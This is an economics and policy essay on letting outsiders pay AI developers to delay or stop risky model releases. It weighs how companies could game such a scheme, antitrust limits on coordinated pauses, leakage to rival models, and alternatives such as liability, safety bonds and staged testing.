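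Reducing a payment may not remove the incentive to game it. In November 2011 the scheme's board cut HFC-23 credits by two-thirds, but *Massive Climate Subsidies to Super Greenhouse Gas Industry to Continue* (EIA, 2011) argued that producers still had a reason to make extra refrigerant. The arithmetic supports this, since at €10 a credit a plant would still have earned about €3.30 for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent it destroyed, and destroying it cost less than €1.

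### Threatening a release that was never planned

A developer may be able to game a buyout right without building anything new. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, and nobody paid it to make that decision. If a buyout right had existed, a less scrupulous developer in the same position could have kept its decision secret, announced a launch date and waited for a buyer.

Carbon buyers have the same difficulty when a factory sells a cut that it would have made anyway. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, judged that about three-quarters of the scheme's credits were unlikely to represent additional cuts. If *s* is the share of buyouts that stop a release the developer had already dropped, then the average cost of each release actually stopped is

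*P*/(1 − *s*).

If the price is $40 million and *s* is three-quarters, the hospitals would pay $160 million for each release they stop. If *s* is four-fifths, they would pay $200 million, which equals the harm they avoid.

Careful checking seems to reduce gaming. Yeo reported that 97 per cent of Germany's Joint Implementation carbon credits were of high environmental quality, whereas more than 80 per cent of those from Russia and Ukraine raised significant concerns. All three countries were bound by the Kyoto Protocol, but each could approve its own projects. Russia had little reason to be strict, because its climate target was already easy to meet. A public fund that approves buyouts with other people's money might be just as lax.

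Preparing a real launch produces evidence, such as customer contracts, a price list and reserved computing capacity. Buyers could demand evidence of this kind that predates any talk of a buyout, and require a refund if an inspector later finds that the developer had already decided against the release. But buyers would then have to wait until preparations were well advanced, when stopping costs more, and a developer could still spend $2 million staging preparations to collect $40 million.

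### Demanding payment again

A developer that has been paid once may threaten to release the model when the money stops. In 2011, as the European Union prepared to stop accepting HFC-23 credits, the Chinese finance official Xie Fei told a reporter that if producers could not trade credits, "they'll stop incinerating the gases." Some news outlets called this blackmail. Xie said that he was only passing on what companies had told him, and that no company would pay to destroy the gas without credits or a legal duty. He managed revenue at a Chinese government fund that received 65 per cent of the income from the credits, so he was not a neutral observer.

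The warning proved partly right. Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020) reported in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* that global HFC-23 emissions rose from 9,600 tonnes in 2009 to 14,500 in 2014 as the payments ended. They attributed the later part of the rise to new factories that vented some of their gas, and to older ones that had switched off some of their equipment for destroying it. China and India then promised to eliminate most of their emissions. If their measures had worked as reported, global emissions would have fallen by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017. Instead, emissions reached a record 15,900 tonnes in 2018. Stanley and colleagues concluded that either the cuts had not fully happened or factories were making refrigerant without reporting it.

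Buyers of a delay can use the time to repair their systems, which weakens the threat and reduces the risk of a second demand when the payments end. A legislature could also follow a temporary purchase with an unpaid ban, as India did when it ordered its producers to destroy the gas in 2016. Either measure still needs outside checks. Stanley and colleagues found the missing cuts by measuring the air at five remote stations, but there is no comparable way to detect an unreported AI model.

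### Inflating the price

A tax can discourage a developer from setting its own price too high, but an appraiser has to rely on the developer's forecasts, which the developer could inflate. A forecast well above the one the developer gave investors or lenders a few months earlier would be suspicious. The appraiser could insist on using the earlier figure, and could hold back part of the payment until the next model's sales show whether the forecast was realistic. However, forecasts for investors are often optimistic too, and adjusting the payment later loses some of the certainty of a price set in advance.

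An average price creates a different problem, called adverse selection, in which the people who gain most from a pricing error are the most likely to come forward. Suppose outsiders must pay $40 million to stop any model of a certain kind, but some of these models are worth $10 million to their developers and others $70 million. A developer with a $10 million model gains $30 million if outsiders stop it, so it has a strong reason to advertise the danger, while one with a $70 million model loses $30 million and will play the danger down. Outsiders could end up spending their money on low-value models that have been advertised as dangerous. They could counter this with independent tests of every model above a certain size, whether or not anyone has complained about it, though many of the models tested would be harmless.

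### A rival that buys out its competitor

Suppose a harmless model would earn its developer $40 million and cost a rival $90 million in profit, mostly by forcing the rival to cut prices. If the price of stopping the release is set at $40 million, the rival gains $50 million by paying it. Customers lose both the new model and the lower prices.

Drug companies have made similar deals. The U.S. Supreme Court case *FTC v. Actavis, Inc* (2013) involved Solvay's patent on AndroGel, a treatment for low testosterone. According to UNCTAD's *Federal Trade Commission v. Actavis Inc* (2020), Solvay sued Actavis and another company that had applied to sell generic versions. In the kind of settlement at issue, the patent holder pays the company it has accused of copying, and that company agrees to stay out of the market for a time. Lawyers call this a reverse payment because the accused company would normally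 pay. Greenberg Traurig wrote in a summary of the ruling that both companies gain and the consumer loses.

The Court required judges to weigh the effects of such payments, rather than presume them illegal or treat them as automatically lawful because a patent was involved. Courthouse News quoted the main factors, which include the payment's size, how it compares with the cost of fighting the lawsuit, whether it pays for some other service, and whether anything else justifies it. A large payment that nobody can explain suggests that the patent holder is buying protection from competition.

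Under a buyout right, investigators could no longer infer a buyer's motive from the amount it paid, because a rival and a hospital would pay the same set price. Investigators would have to look at what the buyer sells and who gave it the money.

A company can also buy a competitor outright and shut down its project. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) found that acquired drug projects were 23.4 per cent less likely to continue in development if they overlapped with the buyer's own products. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that between 5.3 and 7.4 per cent of drug company acquisitions, or about 50 a year, were meant to kill a project. The effect was concentrated in markets with little competition, and the suspicious deals tended to fall just below the size that would trigger an antitrust review.

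These figures are for drugs, and nobody has made a comparable estimate for AI models. But a buyout right would make the tactic easier, because its holder could stop a single product against the owner's will, whereas a drug company has to find a willing seller and pay for a whole business. The clustering below the review threshold also suggests that if only large contributions had to be disclosed, many contributors would give slightly less than the limit.

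The obvious countermeasure is to bar rivals from buying or contributing, and to make every buyer name its donors. These rules reduce the money available and deter donors who want privacy. The ban is also hard to apply to a company that is both a rival and a likely victim, such as a cloud computing company that sells its own AI models and runs the hospital systems a new model threatens. Such a company could be allowed to submit evidence of the danger but not to contribute money.

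### How a charity or a government differs

A charity does not gain customers when a release is blocked, so it has no commercial reason to buy out a harmless model. It may still be too cautious, or secretly act for a rival that funds it. A government can spread the cost of a buyout among taxpayers and answer to voters for the decision, although officials may favour a company they like or partly own.

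American competition law makes a similar distinction. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, including agreements to limit output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Courts would probably apply the rule of reason to a deal between a charity and one developer, because the two do not compete.

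If a statute forces the developer to sell, the developer may not have an agreement with the buyer. But rivals that pooled their money to buy would have an agreement among themselves, and a dominant company that bought alone could face a claim that it was protecting a monopoly. These are inferences, since no court has considered a compulsory buyout of an AI release.

### When laboratories agree to pause together

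Paying one developer to stop may send its customers to another, so a fund might try to pay several at once. The legal risk then depends on how the developers are linked. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which a developer stops work when its model fails a safety test, and others stop related work until they have dealt with the danger. The scheme has four versions, and Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) assesses the main legal risks.

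| Version | Legal position in the United States |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Developers agree with each other to pause | High risk that a court treats the pause as an illegal limit on output |
| Each developer contracts with the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pause | Easier to defend, but one developer's failed test still stops the others |
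| A law requires the pause | Little risk, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

Felstead pointed out that the features that make a pause work also help prove an illegal agreement. Developers will not trust a pause without clear commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, and a prosecutor could use all of these as evidence.

Good intentions may not be a defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thought a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still have to weigh the risk of years of litigation and damages of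 three times the loss.

A charity that paid five developers to pause, on condition that all five accepted, would resemble the auditor version. Each developer would sign only with the charity, but its promise to pause would depend on its competitors' promises. The charity could reduce the risk by paying each developer separately, but it would then sometimes pay four to pause while the fifth took their customers.

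Courts have good reason to be suspicious, because developers could use a pause to keep selling old models at higher prices while saving the cost of new ones. A pause that continued after the danger had been fixed, or that also covered harmless products, would be a warning sign. Felstead favoured a narrow legal route for safety pauses, with conditions to stop them from becoming a cover for ordinary collusion. He thought a statute requiring the pause would be the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. In the meantime, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could say in their guidelines when a pause would get a full hearing under the rule of reason.

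### Speculators who buy the right to resell it

A speculator can profit from the gap between the set price and what the release is worth to other people. In the hospital case, the price is $40 million, the developer and software firms value the release at $140 million, and the hospitals expect $200 million of harm. Suppose a speculator pays the $40 million first and then offers to sell permission for the release. The developer and the software firms would bid up to $140 million. To keep the release stopped, the hospitals would have to pay slightly more than that for something they could have bought at $40 million. The speculator's profit is about

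*v* + *b* − *P* = 40 + 100 − 40 = $100 million.

This would bring back the high payments that a set price was meant to prevent. The profit would be smaller if the software firms could not organize a joint bid, because the developer would then have to bid alone and would offer at most $40 million. Speculation would then be profitable only when the set price was below *v*, and it would usefully penalize developers that named too low a price.

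A speculator who holds the right to buy could also ask for shares or cheap access, instead of money, in return for leaving a release alone. There is no example of a private buyer doing this, but the Commerce Department obtained computing power and staff time from Anthropic while the department controlled the sale of Fable 5. The speculator's threat to use the right is weak if the release doesn't harm it and it has nobody to sell to, because using the right would cost $40 million and bring it nothing. The threat becomes serious when a rival is ready to take over the purchase.

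A buyer may be speculating if the release would not harm it or if it quickly offers to resell the right. The rules could require buyers to show that the release puts them at risk, much as someone who insures a building normally needs a stake in it. They could also ban resale and payments for not using the right. But these bans would also block deals that correct mistakes. If the hospitals discovered after buying that the expected harm was only $20 million, the software firms could not pay them to let the release go ahead.

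Raising the price to $140 million would also remove the speculator's profit, but a developer that received the full amount could make money by building models in order to have them stopped. A rule could prevent this by charging the buyers *v* + *b*, paying the developer only *v*, and giving the rest to the users who lose the model. The hospitals would then have to raise $140 million instead of $40 million.

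### Letting the right lapse and offering less

The holder of a buyout right can let it lapse and then offer the developer less than the set price. Suppose the hospitals may buy a 90-day delay for $15 million, and the delay would cost the developer $8 million. To make the delay more useful, the developer first spends $5 million on a tool that repairs hospital systems and that nobody else would buy. If the hospitals pay the set price, the developer ends up $2 million ahead. But they could let the right lapse and offer $8.1 million instead. Since the $5 million is already spent, the developer would do slightly better to accept than to release the model, though it would lose $4.9 million overall. A developer that expected this would never build the tool, which is an example of what economists call the hold-up problem.

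*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) tested the problem on two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. One model played a seller that could spend $8,000 to adapt a product for one customer. The other played the customer, who valued the product at $10,000 before the change and $22,000 after it. Nobody else wanted it. The researchers told each model to maximize its own side's profit. The 1,440 games covered every combination of 96 business settings, five kinds of contract and three pairings of the models. In half of the settings, all the amounts were three times as large.

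The table shows how often the seller paid for the change. The human figures come from an earlier laboratory experiment by Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz, in which amounts were in euros rather than thousands of dollars, so the change cost €8 instead of $8,000.

| Contract | What happens after the seller decides | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The customer names a price | 41.5% | 0% |
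| Reference price | The same, but both sides have seen a non-binding price of $15,000 | Not tested | 0% |
| Fixed price | The sale takes place at $15,000 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Final option | The customer buys at $15,000 or not at all | 90.9% | 100% |
| Renegotiable option | The customer buys at $15,000 or offers its own price | 67.2% | 0% |

The option worked only when the customer could not make a second offer, and then it worked every time. The sellers had good reason to hold back from adapting the product. When Yao and colleagues told customers that the seller had already adapted it, none offered more than $1,000 on the original figures.

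When the researchers removed the instruction to maximize profit, the sellers made the same choices under the three contracts that were retested. In another 48 games, the researchers lowered the option price until the customer would buy even an unadapted product. No seller paid to adapt it, which indicates that the models had not simply learned to invest whenever a contract included an option.

These results show very little about how companies would behave. The models played each game once, knew every value exactly and had no reputation to protect. Hospitals and developers would deal with each other repeatedly, through people who may resent an unfair offer. The experiment used only two main models, and GPT-6.1 Sol took part in every game. The results would be more relevant if both sides let AI agents negotiate for them. The human results give some support for a final option, since people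 also invested more often under it than under the renegotiable one, but they come from single games between volunteers.

A rule could forbid any deal over the same release after the right lapses. This would protect a developer that prepares in good faith, but it could be disastrous if the hospitals missed the deadline by a day because they were still raising money. Both sides would then want to break the rule, so someone else would have to enforce it. A milder remedy is for the hospitals to pay for the repair tool in advance, which would cost them $5 million even if they never bought the delay.

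### Tactics and countermeasures

Several of these countermeasures work against each other. The last column marks the conflicts.

| Tactic | Warning sign | Countermeasure | Cost | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer builds or exaggerates a danger** | The model becomes more dangerous but no more useful | Pay the developer no more than *v*; test independently | Some honest developers lose money | **Yes:** a price of *v* + *b* deters speculators but rewards this tactic if the developer keeps it all |
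| **Developer threatens a release it had dropped** | No customers, price list or computing capacity | Demand dated launch plans; refund if false | Buyers must wait | **Yes:** waiting leaves less time for independent tests |
| **Developer demands payment again** | A new threat as payments end | Repair systems during the delay; then ban the release | Needs money, legislation and inspection | None |
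| **Developer inflates its price** | Forecasts exceed those given to investors | Use earlier forecasts; settle part of the payment later | Reveals business secrets | **Yes:** later changes undermine a price set in advance |
| **Rival buys out a competitor** | The buyer or a donor sells a similar model | Bar rivals; name all donors | Raises less money | **Yes:** a rule admitting buyers at risk may admit a rival |
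| **Developers collude through a pause** | The pause outlasts the danger | Require the pause by law, or pay each developer separately | Laws are slow; one developer may refuse | **Yes:** paying only if all agree prevents refusals but links competitors |
| **Speculator resells the right** | The buyer faces no harm and soon offers to sell | Admit only buyers at risk; ban resale | Mistaken purchases become permanent | **Yes:** allowing a developer to reclaim a release corrects mistakes but permits resale |
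| **Holder lets the right lapse and offers less** | A lower offer follows the deadline | Ban later deals, or pay for preparations in advance | Blocks useful late deals, or wastes the advance | **Yes:** a ban on later deals also blocks a rescue when fundraising runs late |

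## Testing whether the right would stop unsafe releases

Even if everyone follows the rules, a buyout right can let a harmful release go ahead or stop a beneficial one. Two invented cases help show which changes would prevent each mistake. In both, the release is worth $1 billion to the developer (*v*) and $2 billion to its users (*b*), and the price of stopping it (*P*) is $1 billion, the same as the developer's profit.

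### Two cases that the right gets wrong

In the harmful case, the expected harm (*h*) is $5 billion. Stopping the release would cost the developer and users $3 billion, leaving a net gain of $2 billion. But the outsiders raise only $0.6 billion (*R*), so the release goes ahead.

In the beneficial case, the expected harm is $1 billion, and stopping the release would cause a net loss of $2 billion. One buyer would pay up to $1.5 billion, perhaps because it overestimates the danger or because the rules let a rival contribute. The buyer pays the $1 billion and stops the release.

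The table shows what different changes to the price, the funding or the standing rules (who may buy, and on what conditions) would do.

| Change | Harmful case | Beneficial case |
|---|---|---|
| **Price:** raise it to $3 billion, to include the users' loss | Not repaired; the shortfall grows from $0.4 billion to $2.4 billion | Repaired; the buyer will not pay that much |
| **Price:** cut it to $0.6 billion | Repaired, but the developer loses $0.4 billion | Not repaired |
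| **Funding:** add $0.4 billion of public money | Repaired | Not repaired |
| **Standing:** admit an insurer that expects to lose $1.2 billion | Repaired; the insurer gains by paying alone | Not repaired |
| **Standing:** bar rivals | Not repaired | Repaired only if the price is also above $1 billion |
| **Standing:** require an independent finding that *h* > *v* + *b* | Not repaired | Repaired |

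Barring rivals from contributing might not prevent a purchase. If $0.5 billion of the buyer's $1.5 billion came from a rival, the buyer would still have $1 billion without it, which is exactly enough. The price would be too low even if every buyer had good motives.

Two combinations of changes fix both cases, though no single change does. The first is to charge $3 billion and find a way to raise the money, which would require the outsiders to contribute 60 per cent of the harm they expect, compared with 12 per cent now. The second is to keep the price at $1 billion, add $0.4 billion of public money, and allow a purchase only after an independent finding that the harm exceeds the total benefit. The second is much cheaper, but an official who could make that finding reliably could also veto the release. The payment would then mainly compensate the developer.

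### What outsiders need to know before the release

Outsiders will pay only to prevent a danger they know about. Suppose that, in the harmful case, a release has a 4 per cent chance of causing a disaster costing $125 billion. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) uses this figure, the estimated damage from Hurricane Katrina, as a yardstick. If outsiders think the chance is only 0.5 per cent, they will put the expected harm at about $0.6 billion and refuse to pay $1 billion, even if they have no free-rider problem.

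The right therefore needs a duty to disclose before each release. At a minimum, buyers would need:

- the release date, the intended users, and whether the developer will publish the weights;
- all results from tests of dangerous abilities, including the unfavourable ones, and the conditions of each test;
- known ways round the safeguards, and any incidents during testing;
- a comparison with models already on the market, because only the added danger counts;
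- access for an independent tester, who can check the developer's account.

Publishing the full details could teach attackers how to misuse the model. It would be better to show the details to a few accredited testers, who would publish a range for the likelihood and size of the harm. A single public estimate would also spare 1,000 hospitals from each paying for their own. However, a 30-day notice period that must also cover fundraising would leave the testers very little time to produce it.

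Disclosure also reveals only what the developer knows. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) emphasize in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that the developer and the regulator may both be uncertain about the harm and may honestly disagree about it. Someone then has to produce new evidence, usually by letting a limited group use the model.

### When the harm exceeds anyone's funds

One advantage of a buyout when the possible harm is enormous is that buyers only have to match the developer's profit, however large the damage. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A release with a one-in-3,200 chance of causing that much damage has an expected harm of $5 billion, but the outsiders can still stop it for $1 billion.

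The weakness is that contributions stop rising with the danger once people have given all they can. If the chance of the $16 trillion disaster were one in 160, the expected harm would be $100 billion. Outsiders could still raise only $0.6 billion, so the much more dangerous release would go ahead.

The price also rises with the developer's success. If a model were worth $40 billion to its developer, probably only a government could afford to stop its release permanently. A government can also forbid the release without paying. That makes more sense when the risk is human extinction, because the amount of money people can raise is almost no guide to whether such a release is worth allowing.

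### Buying coal to leave it in the ground

Even a fully funded purchase may fail if another developer releases something similar. The part of the prevented harm that returns in this way is called leakage. If *L* is the share that returns, the purchase is worth its price to the buyers only if

(1 − *L*)*h* > *P*.

In the harmful case, this is true as long as leakage is below 80 per cent.

The term "leakage" comes from climate policy. When a group of countries burns less fuel, the world price falls and other countries burn more. If the group instead extracts less, the price rises and other countries extract more. *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy* (Harstad, 2012) reported that most estimates put this leakage at 5 to 25 per cent of the group's reduction. One long-run study found that it could reach 130 per cent, in which case the policy would increase total emissions.

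Harstad's solution was for the group to buy foreign deposits of coal, oil or gas and leave them unused. Suppose coal sells for $60 a tonne and each tonne burned does $20 of harm. The group closes one of its own mines, and the price rises to $66. A foreign deposit that costs $65 a tonne to extract becomes profitable, so its owner opens a mine and replaces some of the lost coal. The owner earns only $1 a tonne, so the group could have bought the deposit cheaply beforehand. If the group buys every foreign deposit with an extraction cost between $46 and $66, small price changes no longer bring new coal onto the market, and the group can close its own mines without causing leakage.

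Harstad proved that this leads to the best possible outcome for the world, even though some countries never join the group. The proof assumes that the countries keep trading deposits until no two of them could both gain from another trade, and that the buyers act as a single body. When several countries suffer the harm and cannot coordinate, there are also outcomes in which nobody buys a deposit that should stay in the ground.

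The equivalent for AI would be to buy out every developer that could only just profit from releasing a similar model. Some might accept very little. But nobody can move or make a coal deposit, whereas any company with enough chips and skilled staff can train a new model, so the supply of possible sellers may have no clear limit. Harstad acknowledged a milder version of this problem. Countries might search for new deposits just to sell them, which would weaken his result unless the group could pay them not to search. The closest thing to a deposit in AI is probably the stock of advanced chips, but factories keep making more of them.

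A rival that knows about the danger may release its model anyway. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) explains that people have less reason to hold back if they expect others to cause the same harm regardless. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, who said he had dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he realized that "it's happening whether I do it or not." Paying one developer does not change this reasoning for the others.

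### A 12-week delay that works for seven

Suppose outsiders buy a 12-week delay at $100 million a week, or $1.2 billion in all. After seven weeks, a rival releases an equally capable model. Anyone who wanted to misuse the first model can now use the second, so the last five weeks cost $500 million and prevent very little harm. Each useful week therefore costs about $171 million instead of $100 million.

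If an equivalent model becomes available during the delay, the purchase can cost more than the harm it prevents. Suppose the first model would do $150 million of expected harm a week. Preventing that harm for all 12 weeks would save $1.8 billion, but if an equivalent model is available after seven weeks, the delay prevents only $1.05 billion, which is less than the outsiders paid. The outsiders could ask for a clause that ends both the delay and the payments when a named tester confirms that an equivalent model is available. In return, the developer would probably want more for the early weeks, because it would have had the market to itself then.

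Epoch AI, a research organization that combines many tests into a single index of ability, found in July 2026 that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. No model has led for as long since. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

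These figures are a rough guide to leakage. The index measures general ability, and a rival could overtake a model on it without matching its skill at breaking into hospital systems. The new leader may also come from the same developer. Epoch AI's list of record-setting models includes OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro, and a well-written buyout would cover such a successor. Some of the leads may not be real. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 when it passed o1 at 142.7, but the margins of error overlap. These points suggest that a dangerous equivalent might take longer than seven weeks to appear. But it might also appear sooner, because a rival can do the same harm with a slightly worse model that never takes the lead.

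Other comparisons show longer gaps. Epoch AI found that the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This gap matters because nobody can withdraw published weights. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The gap between the two countries is a rough guide to how long a purchase from all the leading American developers might stay effective. For models that run on an ordinary consumer graphics card, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* puts the lag at a year or less.

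These averages don't show how a buyout would change the race. A rival might hurry to win the customers the delayed model would have served. Or it might slow down, since it would have no new competitor to beat and no released model to copy.

### Making the developer pay for the harm

Outsiders would not need to raise any money if the developer had to pay for the damage it caused. In the harmful case, the developer would expect to pay $5 billion in damages to make $1 billion in profit, so it would not release the model. Guerreiro and colleagues proved that charging a developer for the actual harm leads to the best decision for society if the developer and society agree about the danger. In their model, the developer's profit includes the full benefit to users because it charges them the full value of the product, which a real developer does not do.

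Liability works badly when the damage exceeds what the developer owns. Lawyers call such a developer judgment-proof. Suppose the developer has $20 billion in assets. If the $125 billion disaster happens, it loses the $20 billion and the victims bear the rest. If the chance of disaster is 4 per cent, the developer expects to pay only $0.8 billion, less than its profit, so it releases the model.

Disagreement about the danger causes the same failure, even if the developer has unlimited money. If it believes the chance of the disaster is 0.5 per cent, it expects to pay about $0.6 billion and again goes ahead.

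Friedman proposes that the rest of the industry pay whatever the liable developer cannot. He modelled this on the state associations that cover claims when an insurance company fails. A formula would set each developer's share according to its risk, based on measures such as its computing power and its revenue from AI.

In the harmful case, the other developers would face a 4 per cent chance of a $105 billion bill, or $4.2 billion on average. The developer planning the release would still expect to pay only $0.8 billion, so under this plan the others would have to restrain it. They would have good reason to do so, and could even pay it $1 billion to hold back. That would make them the kind of well-funded buyer that the harmful case lacks. But a sensible buyout rule would bar them because they are the developer's rivals, and their agreement could also break competition law. Friedman suggests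 that the statute explicitly exempt safety agreements.

A developer might take more risks if others will cover its losses. The simplest safeguard is to make it spend everything it has before the others pay. Friedman worries that this could bankrupt a company close to a safety breakthrough, or hand its staff and models to a less careful owner. His plan also needs courts to hold the first developer liable, which may be hard if nobody can prove which model attackers used. Even the whole industry could not cover a disaster on the scale of the pandemic.

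The developer could instead post a safety bond, which is money it deposits before the release and loses if an independent body confirms serious harm. If the release would earn $1 billion and carry a 4 per cent chance of disaster, the bond would have to exceed $25 billion to deter it. With a $30 billion bond, the developer's expected loss would be $1.2 billion, which is more than the profit, so it would withhold the model. The bond could also compensate victims, although it would cover only about a quarter of their losses.

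Tying up that much money is expensive. If the developer could earn 5 per cent a year more by investing it elsewhere, a one-year bond would cost it $1.5 billion, enough to stop even a perfectly safe release worth $1 billion. A three-month bond would cost about $0.4 billion but would not cover harm that appeared later. A developer that put the chance of disaster at 0.5 per cent would expect to forfeit only $0.15 billion on top of that cost, so it would still release the model. An insurer could provide the bond for a fee, but Guerreiro and colleagues note that large insurers have been trying to exclude AI from their policies.

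### Testing on a few users first

Guerreiro and colleagues favour a two-stage rule. A regulator first decides whether to allow a full release or limit the model to a test group. After a test, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow a full release or order the developer to withdraw the model.

A limited test can be better than simply stopping a release. Suppose the $5 billion of expected harm reflects an even chance of $10 billion in harm or none. A full release would lose $2 billion on average, and stopping it would gain nothing. A test on 5 per cent of users costs about $0.1 billion, because it causes 5 per cent of the expected harm and provides 5 per cent of the benefit. If the test shows whether the model is harmful, the regulator can release it in the half of cases where it is safe, for an average gain of $1.5 billion. The test is therefore worth about $1.4 billion,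 which a buyout that stopped the model permanently would forgo.

The regulator also has to choose the size of the test. In the model, the chance of learning about the danger from *m* users is

(*m*/*M*)^*a*,

where *M* is the number of users that would guarantee an answer and *a* is between 0 and 1. If *M* is 1 million and *a* is one half, 10,000 users give a 10 per cent chance of an answer and 250,000 give a 50 per cent chance. The first few users add the most information for the harm they risk. So when a full release looks too dangerous, the best choice is always at least a small test, provided that setting one up costs nothing.

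The testing rule works even if the regulator cannot tell what the developer believes. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are at least as optimistic as the regulator. Such a developer will want to test on as many users as the regulator allows and release whenever the regulator approves, so the regulator can set the limit using its own estimate. A tax would have to vary with the developer's optimism to produce the right size of test, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to lower the tax. The testing rule also works when the developer has too little money to pay for the harm.

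The result also assumes that there is only one developer, so leakage cannot occur. The regulator's own beliefs determine what counts as the best outcome, so the proof is no safeguard against a regulator that is wrong or too close to the industry. The developer must also be able to withdraw the model. If it cannot, the rule becomes a choice between allowing the release and forbidding it.

The harm must also grow in proportion to the number of users, which is doubtful for a model that finds security flaws. If a few criminals got into the test group, 5 per cent of users might cause 40 per cent of the harm. The test would then cost $1.85 billion, more than its expected gain of $1.5 billion.

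The paper has not passed peer review, but similar tests already exist. More than 50 financial regulators let companies try new products on limited groups of customers. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model a limited release, called Project Glasswing, to learn about the risks before a wider release.

The next table applies each arrangement to the two original cases. The beneficial case has an assumed 0.8 per cent chance of the same $125 billion disaster, so its expected harm is $1 billion. The developer is assumed to know the true chance.

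| Arrangement | Harmful case | Beneficial case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buyout right** at $1 billion | Released; outsiders raise too little | Stopped by mistake | Free riding, and a price that leaves out users |
| **Liability** with $20 billion in assets | Released; the developer expects to pay $0.8 billion | Released | Damage above the developer's assets |
| **Shared liability** | Stopped only if other developers step in; they expect to pay $4.2 billion | Released; the others expect to pay $0.84 billion, less than a buyout would cost | Depends on cooperation between rivals |
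| **Safety bond** of $30 billion for three months | Stopped; the bond costs the developer about $1.6 billion on average | Released; it costs about $0.6 billion | Late harm, and developers that underestimate the danger |
| **Two-stage testing** | Tested, then released only if the results are good enough | Released at once | Harm that a small test can cause or that nobody can reverse |

### Where a buyout right could still help

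The testing rule relies on a single regulator's estimate of the danger. Suppose the regulator estimates the harm at $2 billion and allows a release worth $3 billion. The hospitals know their systems are weaker than the regulator thinks and estimate the harm at $5 billion. A buyout right would let them act on that knowledge, which is the advantage Kaplow and Shavell saw in set prices.

The best use of such a right is a short delay of a release that the developer can reverse, bought by people who will use the time to protect themselves. In the earlier hospital example, a 90-day delay cost the developer and the software firms $28 million and let the hospitals reduce the expected harm by $140 million. If a rival released an equivalent model after seven weeks, hospitals working at a steady pace would already have reduced the harm by about $76 million, and their repairs would protect them against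 the rival's model too. Leakage therefore reduces the value of this kind of delay much less than the value of one that only postpones the same attacks.

A buyout right could also work alongside liability. If the developer in the harmful case expects to pay $0.8 billion in damages, the release is worth only $0.2 billion to it, and a fair price would fall to that amount. The outsiders' $0.6 billion would more than cover this, so they could still stop the release even if they gave a little less because they expected some compensation. The lower price would make it easier to stop the beneficial release by mistake, so the independent check on harm and benefit would matter even more.
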